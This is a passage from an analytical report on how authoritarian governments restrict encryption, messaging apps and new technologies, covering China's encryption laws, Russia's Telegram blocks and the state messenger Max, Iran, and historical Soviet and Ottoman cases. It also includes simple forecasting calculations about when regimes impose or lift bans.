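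Foreign companies and governments objected while China was trying to join the World Trade Organization. In March 2000, about five months after publishing the directive, the government issued a circular limiting it to specialized products whose core function was encryption. The circular exempted mobile phones, Windows and web browsers, and promised that companies would not have to deposit their keys with a third party.

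Shazeda Ahmed and Steven Weber, cited by Laskai and Segal, argue that economic aims mattered more to the original ban than reading dissidents' messages. The directive covered businesses but not government ministries, and the state wanted Chinese companies to take market share from American ones. The ban still looks like an attempt to read dissidents' messages, and the commission behind it did work with China's spy service. But if Ahmed and Weber are right, the retreat is poor evidence of how the party reacts when it sees a threat to its rule.

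The government was less flexible about private messaging. It banned the encrypted apps Line and KakaoTalk in 2014 and blocked WhatsApp in September 2017. As of 2019, no major Chinese messaging app used end-to-end encryption. In response to foreign protests, the government dropped a requirement in the draft of the 2015 Counterterrorism Law that companies disclose their encryption practices, but the final version still required them to help the authorities decrypt data.

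The National People's Congress's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in force since January 2020, divides encryption into "core" and "common" types, which protect state secrets, and a "commercial" type for everything else. The table shows how the rules differ by use.

| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| State secrets | Strict state control; the encryption is itself a state secret |
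| Other business and private data | Open to citizens and companies, with voluntary testing and equal treatment for foreign suppliers |
| Mass consumer products | No import license |
| Products that affect national security or the public interest | Compulsory testing, and an import license for those that encrypt data |
| Data that the police or security services want | Companies must hand it over under a separate law, the Cybersecurity Law |

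The National People's Congress also barred officials from demanding source code from commercial suppliers, which reversed one of the powers from 1999. Laskai and Segal (2021), in *The Encryption Debate in China*, an update of their earlier paper, attribute the change to officials wanting a stronger encryption industry, partly for blockchain technology, and thinking they needed foreign companies to build one. The government could make this concession because it kept its access to the data. A researcher who coded only the 2020 law would record a loosening, even though WhatsApp was still blocked.

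### Russia's first attempt to block Telegram

Telegram is a messaging app that also lets anyone run a public channel with unlimited followers. The company holds the keys to most chats. Only the optional "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted, so the company cannot read them. Russia's difficulty was therefore partly technical and partly the company's refusal to cooperate.

*Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) recounts that Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, had to sell his stake in VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook, in 2014 after he refused to give the FSB security service information on opposition politicians and activists. A later law required online services to give the FSB their decryption keys on request. Telegram said it could not comply, and in April 2018 a Moscow court ordered the app blocked.

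Roskomnadzor, the state communications regulator, told internet providers to block the IP addresses of Telegram's servers. Telegram moved its traffic to cloud servers run by Amazon and Google, which many unrelated businesses also used, and the regulator blocked those too. At the peak it was blocking roughly 18 million addresses. Online shops, games and business services stopped working, while most Telegram users stayed connected.

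Kolomychenko explains that many providers lacked equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines the traffic itself and can recognize an app even after its address changes. Roskomnadzor stopped blocking millions of addresses because doing so risked paralyzing the whole Russian internet. In June 2020 it lifted the ban on Telegram, citing founder Pavel Durov's willingness to help fight terrorism. Officials then adopted the app so enthusiastically that rumors spread of a secret deal with the FSB.

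Meanwhile, the government was acquiring the filtering capacity it had lacked. The 2019 "Sovereign Internet" law made providers install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls, and the state has since used it to block Facebook, YouTube and X.

### The second attempt, and Max

In 2025 the Russian technology company VK launched a messenger called Max, and officials began to accuse Telegram, which they had previously praised, of helping fraudsters and foreign spies. InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026) and Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) give dates for most of the steps that followed.

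| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Block on Signal, an encrypted messenger |
| August 2025 | Block on Telegram and WhatsApp calls |
| September 2025 | Max compulsory on every new phone and tablet |
| February 2026 | Full block on WhatsApp; Telegram slowed nationwide |
| March–April 2026 | Near-total block on Telegram |

This time the equipment worked. In early April, only 5% of attempts to use Telegram without a VPN succeeded, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, likewise reported that tests by the measurement project OONI showed signs of blocking 95% of the time.

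Many people got around the block. OSW estimates that at least 40% of Russians use a VPN, whereas only about 3% of Chinese internet users were paying for such tools when Chen and Yang did their research. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) reports that Russians downloaded the five most popular VPNs from Google's app store 9.2 million times in March 2026, 14 times as often as a year earlier. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when China blocked Instagram.

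It is unclear how many users Telegram lost. A widely reported fall of only 1.5% compares the first quarter of 2026 with the previous one, so it mostly predates the near-total block. In June, Antipov reported in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026) that the audiences of both apps had shrunk by almost half since the start of the year. BFM.ru's *Российская аудитория WhatsApp начала расти в этом году впервые после начала блокировки* (2026) reported that by October WhatsApp had a third fewer users than before the blocks but had been growing since July, and that Telegram was up 26% on the year. These figures probably measure different things, but they suggest that the blocks hurt both apps for a while without driving most people away for good.

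Max is a weak substitute so far. It has more than 107 million accounts, but OSW reports that people limit their use of it because they expect surveillance. InterSecLab captured the app's traffic just before encryption and found that VK's servers can read every message. The app also uploads the user's whole address book, and it can stop working until the user turns off a VPN. InterSecLab found no evidence that the company or the state had used these features against a particular person. Even loyal officials keep Max on a separate phone, and one source told reporters that some remove the phone's microphone and camera.

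Some users turned to KakaoTalk, China's WeChat and the Turkish app BiP, but in March these had only about 3.3 million Russian users combined, compared with Telegram's 94 million or more. BiP and KakaoTalk also began to fail in July, according to InternetUA's *У Росії блокують месенджери, що стали альтернативою Telegram* (2026), which relied on a Ukrainian government agency with an obvious interest in the story.

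The block also hurt the regime. In the second half of March, pro-government Telegram channels lost about 40% of their views, while opposition channels lost only 17% because their readers were more likely to have VPNs. Soldiers lost a tool they used at the front, and 85% of companies surveyed described the effects of the internet restrictions as critical or significant. Putin's approval rating fell from 75.1% in February to 65.6% in April, although rising prices, higher taxes and the war probably also contributed.

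In April, Putin told lawmakers that it was "counterproductive" to rely only on bans. The government postponed a charge on foreign internet traffic and a compulsory register of phones, both meant to make VPNs harder to use, according to InternetUA's *Росіяни почали протестувати проти кремля, але не через війну* (2026). The block remained in place, and in July the FSB charged Durov with aiding terrorism, although the Kremlin was still posting on Telegram every day, according to Gea's *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with aiding terrorism* (2026). In October, the digital ministry proposed using AI to make VPN blocking 95% effective, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти задумали массово блокировать VPN у россиян с помощью искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

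Russian authorities first justified the slowdown as a way to fight fraud, and later as a way to prevent sabotage. The FSB said that Ukrainian agents had used a dating chatbot on Telegram to recruit 46 young Russians for attacks. That could be true, and a country at war has reason to worry about it, but it does not explain why the state also works so hard to keep people from independent news. OSW concludes that Putin and his security services see this isolation as a guarantee of the regime's safety. The coding should therefore include both national security and regime survival as motives.

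### Iran kept its ban

Iran banned Telegram in the same month as Russia. About 40 million Iranians, half the population, used it at the time. The authorities had blocked it for roughly two weeks during the protests of December 2017 and January 2018, and the judiciary ordered a permanent block on April 30, 2018. President Hassan Rouhani publicly criticized the order. Many Iranians kept using Telegram through VPNs or modified versions of the app.

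Millions of people evaded the Telegram bans in Russia and Iran, but only Russia lifted its ban, so widespread evasion is not enough to predict that a government will back down. In December 2024, Iran unblocked WhatsApp after more than two years but left Telegram blocked. Protesters had used Telegram to organize just before Iran banned it, while Russia's ban began as a dispute over encryption keys. That difference may explain why Iran persisted, though two cases can't prove it.

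### The BlackBerry dispute

Some governments threaten a ban mainly to get access. In August 2010, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would suspend messaging, email and web browsing on BlackBerry phones from October 11, because the encrypted data went straight to servers abroad, beyond the reach of its authorities. The country had about half a million BlackBerry users. Saudi Arabia ordered a block on BlackBerry's messaging service at about the same time.

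Neither country imposed a lasting ban. Within days, Saudi Arabia let the service continue after progress in talks that reportedly involved placing a server in the kingdom. Three days before the Emirati deadline, the regulator said BlackBerry now complied with its rules. Nobody published the full terms, so outsiders don't know how much the authorities can read.

A deal was possible because the Canadian manufacturer, Research In Motion, could decrypt ordinary BlackBerry messages and wanted to keep selling phones in the Gulf. It said it could not decrypt corporate email, because its business customers held those keys. A forecaster who sees a threatened ban should therefore ask whether the supplier can give access and whether it would rather do so than leave the market. The supplier of a fully end-to-end encrypted service can give much less access unless it redesigns the service.

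Telegram holds the keys to most of its chats, so it can give governments the messages themselves, and governments still use blocks to bargain with it. When Iraq blocked the app in November 2026, it gave the company 30 days to correct violations, according to m24.ru's *Мессенджер Telegram заблокировали в Ираке* (2026). Russia has tried fines as well, and Telegram's overdue debts there passed 59 million rubles in December, according to ComNews's *В России долги Telegram по штрафам превысили 59 млн руб* (2026). That amount, about $710,000, is unlikely to persuade an international company to hand over its users' messages.

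### Democracies want access too

When American officials criticized China's draft counterterrorism law in 2015, a Chinese spokesman accused them of double standards. He had a point, because democracies also try to gain access to encrypted messages.

The United States long restricted exports of strong encryption. Even after relaxing its policy in 2000, it still required a technical review before sale, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). Britain in 2016 and Australia in 2018 passed laws that let the authorities order companies to help them read data. In early 2025, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. India pressed Research In Motion for access to BlackBerry messages, as the Gulf states had. France arrested Durov in 2024, accusing Telegram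 of doing too little about crime and failing to cooperate with the police.

Democracies sometimes even block an app. Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp nationwide three times in 2015 and 2016 because it had not handed over data for criminal investigations. Each time, a higher court lifted the block within about a day.

States of every kind demand access, so the demand is a poor sign that rulers fear for their power. Brazil's quick reversals suggest that a block is a better sign when no independent court is likely to overturn it, as in Russia and Iran. The authorities in both countries also wanted to stop political opposition, not only crime, and Russia made people install a messenger that its operator can read. These are better signs too, and none of the democracies above showed them, though secret orders like Britain's make it hard for outsiders to be sure how far a government has gone.

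### What failed bans teach a forecaster

In 2020, a forecaster could easily have made the mistake of concluding that Russia no longer minded Telegram. A rough calculation shows how strongly a ban suggests that rulers feel threatened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that rulers see an app as a threat, and that they would ban it 40% of the time if they do and 5% of the time if they don't, perhaps over fraud. A ban then raises the chance that they feel threatened to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.025), or 89%.

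If the ban then fails only because the equipment is poor, the failure is not evidence about whether the government feels threatened, so the probability that it does stays at 89%. Lifting the ban is some evidence that it does not. But if threatened governments with poor equipment lift failed bans 60% of the time and others do so 90% of the time, the probability drops only to 84%. These inputs are all guesses, and the estimate would fall much further if threatened governments almost never lifted failed bans.

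Russia's fear may also have faded and then returned. Officials would hardly have made Telegram their main channel if they had still thought it as dangerous as they did in 2018. The war changed what they had to lose, and Durov's arrest in France reportedly made them doubt his loyalty, according to bne IntelliNews' *Move to block Telegram is a major escalation of Russia's digital crackdown*. Either way, six years passed between the end of one ban and the start of the next, so forecasters should have given a low probability to a new ban in 2021 alone.

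The government's preparations were easier to observe than its fears. Russia installed filtering equipment from 2019, then used it to slow down Twitter in 2021 and to block other foreign platforms from 2022. It launched Max in 2025 and made it compulsory that September, before blocking Telegram again. Kolomychenko argues that any foreign platforms still open in Russia remain so only because they have no viable domestic alternative yet. But even improved filters cannot remove an open-weight AI model that people have already copied to their own computers.

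Forecasters should also ask separately whether a state will order a ban and whether the ban will work. "Will Russia order a block on Telegram in 2018?" would have resolved Yes, but "Will most Russian users lose access?" would have resolved No. Russia's 2018 and 2026 blocks are both level 2 on the severity scale, although the later one was far more effective.

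## Who decides: the role of non-technical elites

The party ideologues, security chiefs, generals and clerics who have power over technology policy usually have no training in the technology, and neither do most presidents. When Russian authorities ordered the first block on Telegram in 2018, they either did not know or did not care that many internet providers lacked the equipment to enforce it. Leaders without technical training still have to judge how much a technology threatens them, so a forecaster needs to know where their estimates come from and whose estimate determines policy.

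A lack of technical training does not by itself make a politician fear new technology. Dmitry Medvedev and Vladimir Putin both studied law in Leningrad, but Medvedev toured Silicon Valley while Putin called the internet a CIA project.

### How non-specialists come to see a danger

Rulers often judge a technology more by events than by how it works. In the early 2010s, protests at home and revolutions abroad persuaded many of them that the internet was dangerous, though few could have checked how much it had contributed. Personal embarrassment can also persuade a ruler, as Tunisia's president needed no one to explain why a video about his jet was a problem.

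Leaders without technical knowledge fill gaps in their understanding of AI with analogies to older media. In November 2025, Putin described language models as one of the most important tools for spreading information, able to shape the worldviews of whole countries, according to TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. A politician might describe a television network similarly, and the natural response to a foreign television network is to build your own. The analogy fits poorly with AI agents that write software or find security flaws, so a ruler who relies on the analogy may be slow to notice what agents can do.

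Briefings and the choice of who gives them also matter. China's Politburo, the top leadership body of the Communist Party, holds a study session roughly every six weeks with a lecture by an outside expert. A professor from Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured on AI in April 2025, and a law professor lectured on governing the internet that November. Any secret briefings from the security services would leave no public record.

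Soviet leaders were wary of their own security service's analysis. According to *Putin, the Internet, and Popular Conspiracies* (Soldatov, 2014), party bosses kept the KGB out of intelligence analysis, and it had no analytical department until 1989. Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB before he led the country, had its reports reviewed by advisers recruited from elsewhere. A ruler without such advisers may mistake a security officer's suspicions for findings.

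### The usual camps

The table gives the position each group tends to take, with an exception for each. It is a rule of thumb and does not come from a dataset.

| Group | Usual emphasis | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Security services | Plots, foreign agents and messages they cannot read | Russia's FSB ordered an AI assistant for its own officers |
| Propaganda organs | Rival accounts of events | Russian officials embraced Telegram after the first ban |
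| Clerics | Immorality and lost religious authority | Hassan Rouhani, a cleric, criticized Iran's Telegram ban |
| Economic ministries | Growth and investment | The Soviet finance minister opposed a national computer network |
| Technology firms | Sales and foreign markets | VK, the maker of Max, gains when Russia blocks foreign rivals |
| Modernizing leaders | Catching up with richer countries | Xi Jinping promotes AI and demands party control of the internet |

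Most of the exceptions occur because a group changes sides when the technology serves its own work or a restriction hurts its competitors. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe an FSB assistant that would have combined media monitoring with restricted databases so that officers could look up people and events. The contractor never delivered a working system.

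Clerics do not always get their way even in a theocracy. In 2014, Grand Ayatollah Naser Makarem Shirazi declared fast mobile internet contrary to Islamic law, and Rouhani's government introduced it anyway.

The balance between camps can decide the outcome even if nobody changes his mind. In the original example in the first section, the ruler adopts the technology if he thinks the risk of losing power will stay below about 12%. Suppose his security chief puts the risk at 20% and his economy minister puts it at 6%. If the ruler gives the security chief's view a weight of w, his own estimate is

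20w + 6(1 − w)

This passes 12% once w exceeds about 43%. A ruler who trusts the two men equally refuses the technology, and one who gives the security chief a weight of 40% adopts it. Real rulers can also adopt it with restrictions, so the switch is rarely this abrupt. But a reshuffle can change policy even when the technology hasn't changed.

### From Medvedev's blog to Putin's "CIA project"

Medvedev opened a blog on LiveJournal in 2009 and later joined Twitter. *Turning the Virtual Tables*, a study of how governments respond to online opposition, cites a 2010 report from Harvard's Berkman Center that found Russia's political blogosphere free and open to people of all views.

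On April 24, 2014, at a media forum in St. Petersburg, Putin told a blogger that the internet had begun as a CIA project. CBS News reported that he thought it was still developing as one, and that Russia needed to fight for its interests online. He also complained that Yandex, the Russian search company, once had to accept Americans and Europeans in its management. Yandex lost more than $1 billion in market value.

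Soldatov attributes this to Putin still thinking like a mid-level KGB officer of the late 1980s, who assumed any link between two organizations was permanent. Soldatov mentions a member of parliament who had recently announced, citing former KGB staff, that the CIA wrote the songs of the Russian rock band Kino.

Putin's KGB past explains the style of his remark about the CIA better than it explains the change in policy. He had the same past when he became president in 2000, and he left the internet largely alone for the next twelve years. For four of those years he was Medvedev's prime minister and widely regarded as the more powerful of the two, so the change was not simply a result of Putin replacing Medvedev. The protests of 2011–12 fit the timing better, because the blacklist law followed them within months, almost two years before the CIA remark. Edward Snowden's revelations about American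 surveillance began in June 2013, too late to have started the crackdown, though Russian officials then used them to argue for "national sovereignty" online.

Putin's background may still have shaped how he understood the protests. A former intelligence officer might suspect foreign interference where another politician would see angry voters. But his KGB past seems to explain so much only in hindsight. A forecaster who relied on his biography in 2000 would have expected a crackdown about twelve years too early.

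The economic camp had meanwhile stopped fighting, at least in public. In June 2014, Putin met the heads of the internet industry for the first time in more than a decade. According to Global Voices' *Meeting with Putin, Industry Leaders Ditch Users on Digital Rights* (2014), nobody asked him a direct question about the repressive internet laws of the previous few years. The executives may have been afraid or hoping for favors, but either way the government could expect little resistance to the next law.

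### Moving the internet closer to the top

China and Iran both created high-level bodies to coordinate internet policy, with very different results. In February 2014, Xi Jinping became chair of a new party group on cybersecurity and information technology, replacing one led by the premier. The party made the group a permanent commission in 2018. Its office, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also regulates online content, so the people who advise the top leader on the internet also write and enforce many of the rules.

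Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, created the Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012. The president chairs it, but its members include the head of the judiciary, the head of state broadcasting and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. These members remained rivals. In 2018 the judiciary ordered a ban on Telegram, and President Rouhani, who chaired the council, objected but could not stop it.

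Divided authority makes bans easier to impose than to lift. Suppose any of three offices can order a ban, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly chance of a ban is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If lifting it requires all three to agree, and each would agree half the time, a proposal to lift it has only a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance of success. Real offices are not independent, because they watch each other and answer to the same leader. But the asymmetry may partly explain why Iran kept its Telegram ban while Russia dropped its first one.

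Creating a high-level body shows that a subject matters to the leadership, but not that the leadership fears it. Xi took charge of several new groups at about that time, including one on economic reform. Iran's council came after the protests of 2009, but also after the Stuxnet computer worm, a threat from foreign states, had damaged the country's nuclear program.

### The Soviet computer network

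A state can also fail to adopt a technology without its rulers deciding that it is dangerous. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologues condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a pseudoscience. The party reversed this verdict within about ten years without changing its doctrine. In October 1961, just in time for a party congress, Soviet scientists published a collection called *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, as Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*.

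Official approval did not produce a network. In the late 1950s, Colonel Anatoly Kitov proposed a computer system to help run the economy and defense. Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR tried to create its internet in the 1960s* reports that he took the idea to Nikita Khrushchev but criticized the Ministry of Defense too harshly, and lost his job and party membership. Viktor Glushkov then designed a larger network, OGAS, to manage the whole economy.

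Glushkov's network would have given whoever ran it detailed figures from factories across the country. Factory managers had reason to prefer reports they could adjust, and ministries did not want another agency to hold their data. In 1970 the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan, and the Politburo approved only a reduced version. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces such proposals through the many party and government agencies that debated and revised them. Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes numerous failed attempts to build such a network between 1959 and 1989, and in ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* he stresses the institutions' conflicting interests.

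The main losers from the proposed Soviet computer network would have been officials within the state, and there is little sign that the Politburo feared for its own power. Ideology may have mattered more than the surviving documents suggest, because a fight between ministries produces more paperwork than an idea that nobody dares to propose. Even so, recording the Soviet Union as a regime that refused computer networks out of fear would probably get the motive wrong. Analysts could make the same mistake with AI if a ministry slows down a project to avoid losing staff or control of its data.

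### Who is in charge of AI

In Russia, responsibility for AI has moved closer to the president. The government had set up an analytical center under the digital ministry, but Putin said in November 2025 that it lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry, according to the law firm KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). In February 2026, he created a presidential commission on AI.

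Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) lists the members of Russia's AI commission. Two economic managers co-chair it: Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to Putin and former economy minister. The heads of the FSB and the defense ministry are ordinary members, alongside the finance minister and German Gref, who runs Sberbank, the country's largest bank and a developer of AI models. The commission's duties include analyzing "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinating measures against them, which gives the security officials an opportunity to raise their concerns.

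So far the promoters seem to be ahead. In June 2026, Grigorenko said the government had set nearly 200 AI adoption targets covering 20 federal agencies, according to Russia's Institute of the Information Society (2026). Officials who have to meet adoption targets have a reason to resist a ban.

In China, different offices promote AI and control it politically, so both efforts can increase at the same time. The economic planning agency coordinates a national plan to spread AI through the economy, while the Cyberspace Administration polices what chatbots may tell the public. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, wrote that DeepSeek's success had pushed AI to the top of the country's technology agenda, and expected local officials, in their enthusiasm, to back weak companies.

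It is harder to tell who decides in Iran. The vice president for science presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025, which suggests that promoters of AI had some influence then. After the war and the internet shutdown of 2026, an organization chart from 2025 is a poor guide to who decides now.

### What leaders say they fear

A ruler might fear what AI tells his citizens, what foreign rivals could do with it, or losing control over it. Leaders have expressed all three fears, with different emphasis.

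| Speaker and date | Stated worry | Kind of fear |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, November 2023 | Western models "cancel" Russian culture | What AI tells citizens |
| Xi, April 2025 | "Unprecedented risks"; AI must remain controllable | Loss of control, not defined |
| Putin, November 2025 | Models shape worldviews; Russia depends on foreign systems | What AI tells citizens; rivals |
| Putin, November 2026 | Outsiders could switch AI off or use it covertly; foreign models spread foreign values | Rivals; what AI tells citizens |
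| Xi, November 2026 | Security risks; AI must stay under human control | Loss of control |

Putin has fairly consistently expressed distrust of foreign AI. In a 2023 speech, reported in Meduza's *Cancellation in the digital space* (2023), he called Western models "xenophobic" and wanted Russian ones rooted in traditional culture. Three years later, he warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people, according to Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026). He also said Russia must not let someone abroad press a button and make everything stop working, alluding to foreign companies that had left Russia and stranded their customers.

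Putin shows less concern about the technology itself. In the same speech, he said that AI had reached a new level of autonomy and called for its wider use, according to m24.ru's *Путин призвал сделать внедрение ИИ в России более массовым* (2026).

Putin's complaint resembles an argument by Ben Dubow, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, that chatbots threaten autocrats because they learn mostly from material produced in democracies. A censor can block a search engine's links one at a time, but a chatbot composes a new answer each time, and people may come to trust it as an everyday assistant. Dubow also expected China's content rules to limit its technical progress. That prediction looks weaker now, since the best open-weight models are Chinese.

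Xi's statements are more about opportunity. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the official summary of the April session, is mostly about chips, research, data and talent. Near the end, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. He did not name the risks. Politburo members discussed the lecture, but the summary leaves out what they said.

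Counting words in such a text would be misleading, because Xi used "controllable" in two senses. He asked for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, which in Chinese policy language means a supply that foreigners cannot cut off, and for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, which concerns how the technology behaves. The word "safety" is also ambiguous. European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* argues that in China "AI safety" means the security of the regime and not the protection of users. That is too broad, because the Chinese term covers both safety and security, but it is a useful warning against assuming the phrase means what it would at a Western laboratory.

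The November 2025 session on governing the internet reveals more about political control. Xi demanded unified party leadership over the online world and wanted officials to get better at using the internet to learn what people want. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), concluded that the party still worries about controlling online discussion but that Xi sees AI more as a help than a threat. A year later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also urged the region's economies to spread AI through industry.

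Both leaders may have tailored these statements to their audiences. Xi had reason to look responsible beside Donald Trump, who rejected global rules at the same meeting. Putin gave his 2023, 2025 and 2026 speeches at a conference hosted by Sberbank, which sells Russian models and so benefits from warnings about foreign ones. RIA Novosti's *Путин: модель ИИ незаметно формирует ценностный код у миллионов людей* (2026) names Sberbank as the host of the 2026 conference. In these reported remarks, neither leader mentioned citizens using AI to organize protests, though China's censors treat organizing as the greater danger on social media. Leaders may not fear this use of AI yet, or they may not want to publicize the idea.

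Promises not to ban AI deserve the same caution. Putin said in 2024 that AI was "impossible to ban", and Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that schools were to teach this line. In November 2026, he advised against excessive bans and said that blocking the technology was plainly impossible, according to Life.ru's *Путин призвал развивать ИИ в интересах России без избыточных запретов* (2026). He had also called relying on bans "counterproductive" in April, but the Telegram block stayed in place. Russia could promote AI in general and still block ChatGPT, especially once officials considered a domestic substitute good enough.

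### Signs that a camp is winning

Appointments and procedures are better evidence than speeches because they change who can say no. These signs would suggest that the security camp is gaining:

- A security chief takes the chair of the body that coordinates AI, or its staff move to a security agency.
- The government drops its adoption targets or stops reporting on them.
- Industry leaders stop objecting to new restrictions in public, or lose control of their companies.
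- A court, prosecutor or security service orders a restriction without going through the coordinating body.
- The leader begins to describe AI made at home as a danger too. A domestic model answers the fear of foreign values, but it does not stop citizens from using AI against the government.

The opposite changes favor the promoters. A new high-level commission favors neither side until its chair and powers are known.

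A forecaster can roughly estimate how much such a sign should change a forecast. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of blocking a major foreign chatbot next year, and a security chief takes over AI policy before 30% of such blocks but in only 5% of cases where no block follows. After a takeover, the chance of a block rises to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.045), or 40%. Without one, it falls only to about 8%, because most blocks come without that warning. These inputs are guesses, and in a closed system the forecaster may not learn of the appointment until the block is already in force.

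## Competing explanations and how to tell them apart

Many of the restrictions described so far look like attempts by rulers who feared losing power to keep it, but most have at least one other possible explanation. A government may restrict a technology to protect local companies or to keep out a hostile foreign state. It may also do so because it has just acquired the equipment, or because a friendly government imposed the same restriction. The explanation matters for forecasting because each one has different warning signs. If China blocked foreign websites mainly to help its own companies, trade talks would be a better guide to the next block than protests.

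### Fear for survival

A richer country pays more tax, so a ruler certain of keeping power would have good reason to want growth. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) tries to explain why some rulers block useful technologies anyway. Older theories, like the one behind Milner's work on the internet, blame groups that expect to lose from the change. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a group strong enough to block a technology could usually allow it and tax the winners, so it has a reason to block the technology only if adoption would also weaken its hold on power. They call this the political replacement effect.

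A technology can weaken a ruler even if nobody uses it directly against him. It may enrich a rival group, as factories enriched businessmen in the 19th century. It may also force him to spread out soldiers he had concentrated in rebellious regions, because after a large economic change he no longer knows where trouble will start.

In their basic model, three numbers determine the ruler's choice. The technology multiplies output by α. The ruler's advantage over challengers is μ, and γ is how many times larger that advantage is if he keeps the technology out. He adopts it if

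α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The bracketed expression on the left is the ruler's chance of keeping power if he adopts, and the right side is his chance if he blocks. Neither can go below 0 or above 1. The last term, α − 1, lowers his chance of keeping power if he blocks, because citizens are more willing to replace a ruler who denies them the gain. This is the same comparison as the inequality in the first section, except that both risks now depend on how secure the ruler already is.

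The table uses invented values of 1.1 for α and 2.5 for γ. The value of each choice is the chance of keeping power multiplied by output, with today's output set to 1.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Keeps power if he adopts | Keeps power if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.05) | 55% | 52.5% | 0.605 | 0.525 | Adopts |
| Middling (0.20) | 70% | 90% | 0.77 | 0.90 | Blocks |
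| Strong (0.45) | 95% | 100% | 1.045 | 1.00 | Adopts |

A weak ruler adopts new technology because refusing would make his position even worse. A strong ruler adopts it too because the added risk to him is small. A ruler in the middle blocks it because he has an advantage worth protecting and a real chance of losing it. Acemoglu and Robinson also find that rulers are more likely to block when holding office brings them large profits from the old economy, such as land rents. They are less likely to block when a foreign power threatens them, because a backward country is easier to invade.

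Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the 19th century, though they call their readings speculative. The landed elites of Britain and later Germany felt secure and accepted industry, while those of Russia and Austria-Hungary feared replacement and resisted it. One weakness is that nobody measured μ beforehand. A historian who already knows that Austria-Hungary distrusted railways can easily conclude that its rulers must have been moderately insecure, but a forecaster has to rate a ruler's security before seeing what he does.

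For digital technology, the best evidence that regimes act out of fear for their survival is still that China's censors deleted posts about protests from Chinese sites even when the posts supported the government. They would not need to do that to protect companies or keep out foreign powers. Fear for survival is a poor explanation for the failure of the Soviet computer network, which seems to have resulted from rivalry between ministries.

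### The Ottoman printing press

Printing with movable type began in Europe around 1450, and by 1480 more than 110 presses were operating in Western Europe. The Ottoman state did not approve printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic characters, until 1726. The first approved book came out in 1729.

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) rejects the idea that the Ottomans were simply hostile to new technology. Ottoman soldiers began using firearms within a few decades of encountering them in the 1380s. The empire also had skilled printers. The sultans let Jewish immigrants open a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened one in the 1560s, but neither group was allowed to print in Arabic characters.

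Coşgel and colleagues argue that printing and firearms had opposite effects on the sultan's legitimacy, meaning people's willingness to accept his rule and pay his taxes. Religious scholars taught mostly by word of mouth and told people that the sultan had a right to rule. Cheap books would have ended the scholars' control over knowledge and made them less useful to him. Firearms, by contrast, made his soldiers more effective in battle and at collecting taxes.

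Their model allows for partial restriction, which Acemoglu and Robinson's yes-or-no choice leaves out. Let θ be output under the uses the ruler permits, where 1 means a complete ban, and let k measure how quickly those uses erode his ability to tax. His revenue is then proportional to

θ × e^(−kθ)

which is highest when θ equals 1/k. Suppose unrestricted use would double output. The ruler permits everything if k is 0.5 or less and bans the technology if k is 1 or more. If k is 0.8, he stops at a θ of 1.25, which gives up three quarters of the possible gain. European rulers had a lower k because they depended less on the Church by 1450. They mostly censored particular books, and printers could move to a neighboring state if one ruler became too strict.

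The theory can also explain why the Ottomans relented. By the 18th century, corruption and favoritism had damaged the religious scholars' reputation, and the sultans relied more on local notables to keep order and collect taxes. Even then, the government licensed only selected printers and barred them from printing religious books until 1802.

The evidence for the original ban on printing is weaker than many historians suggest. They often cite an edict of 1485 that threatened printers with death, but nobody has produced the document, and a critic pointed out in 1916 that the archives held no edicts from before 1553. The permission of 1726 is better evidence because its wording implies that the sultan was lifting a restriction.

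Concern for calligraphers' jobs may also have limited Ottoman printing. Khabar Keslan's *Pluralism's Imprint*, a magazine article, says the sultan reserved religious texts for handwritten copies to appease calligraphers as well as theologians. Demand for printed books was probably low too. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2% to 3% even around 1800, and the approved presses published only 33 books in the 18th century, though they could not print the religious texts that readers probably wanted most.

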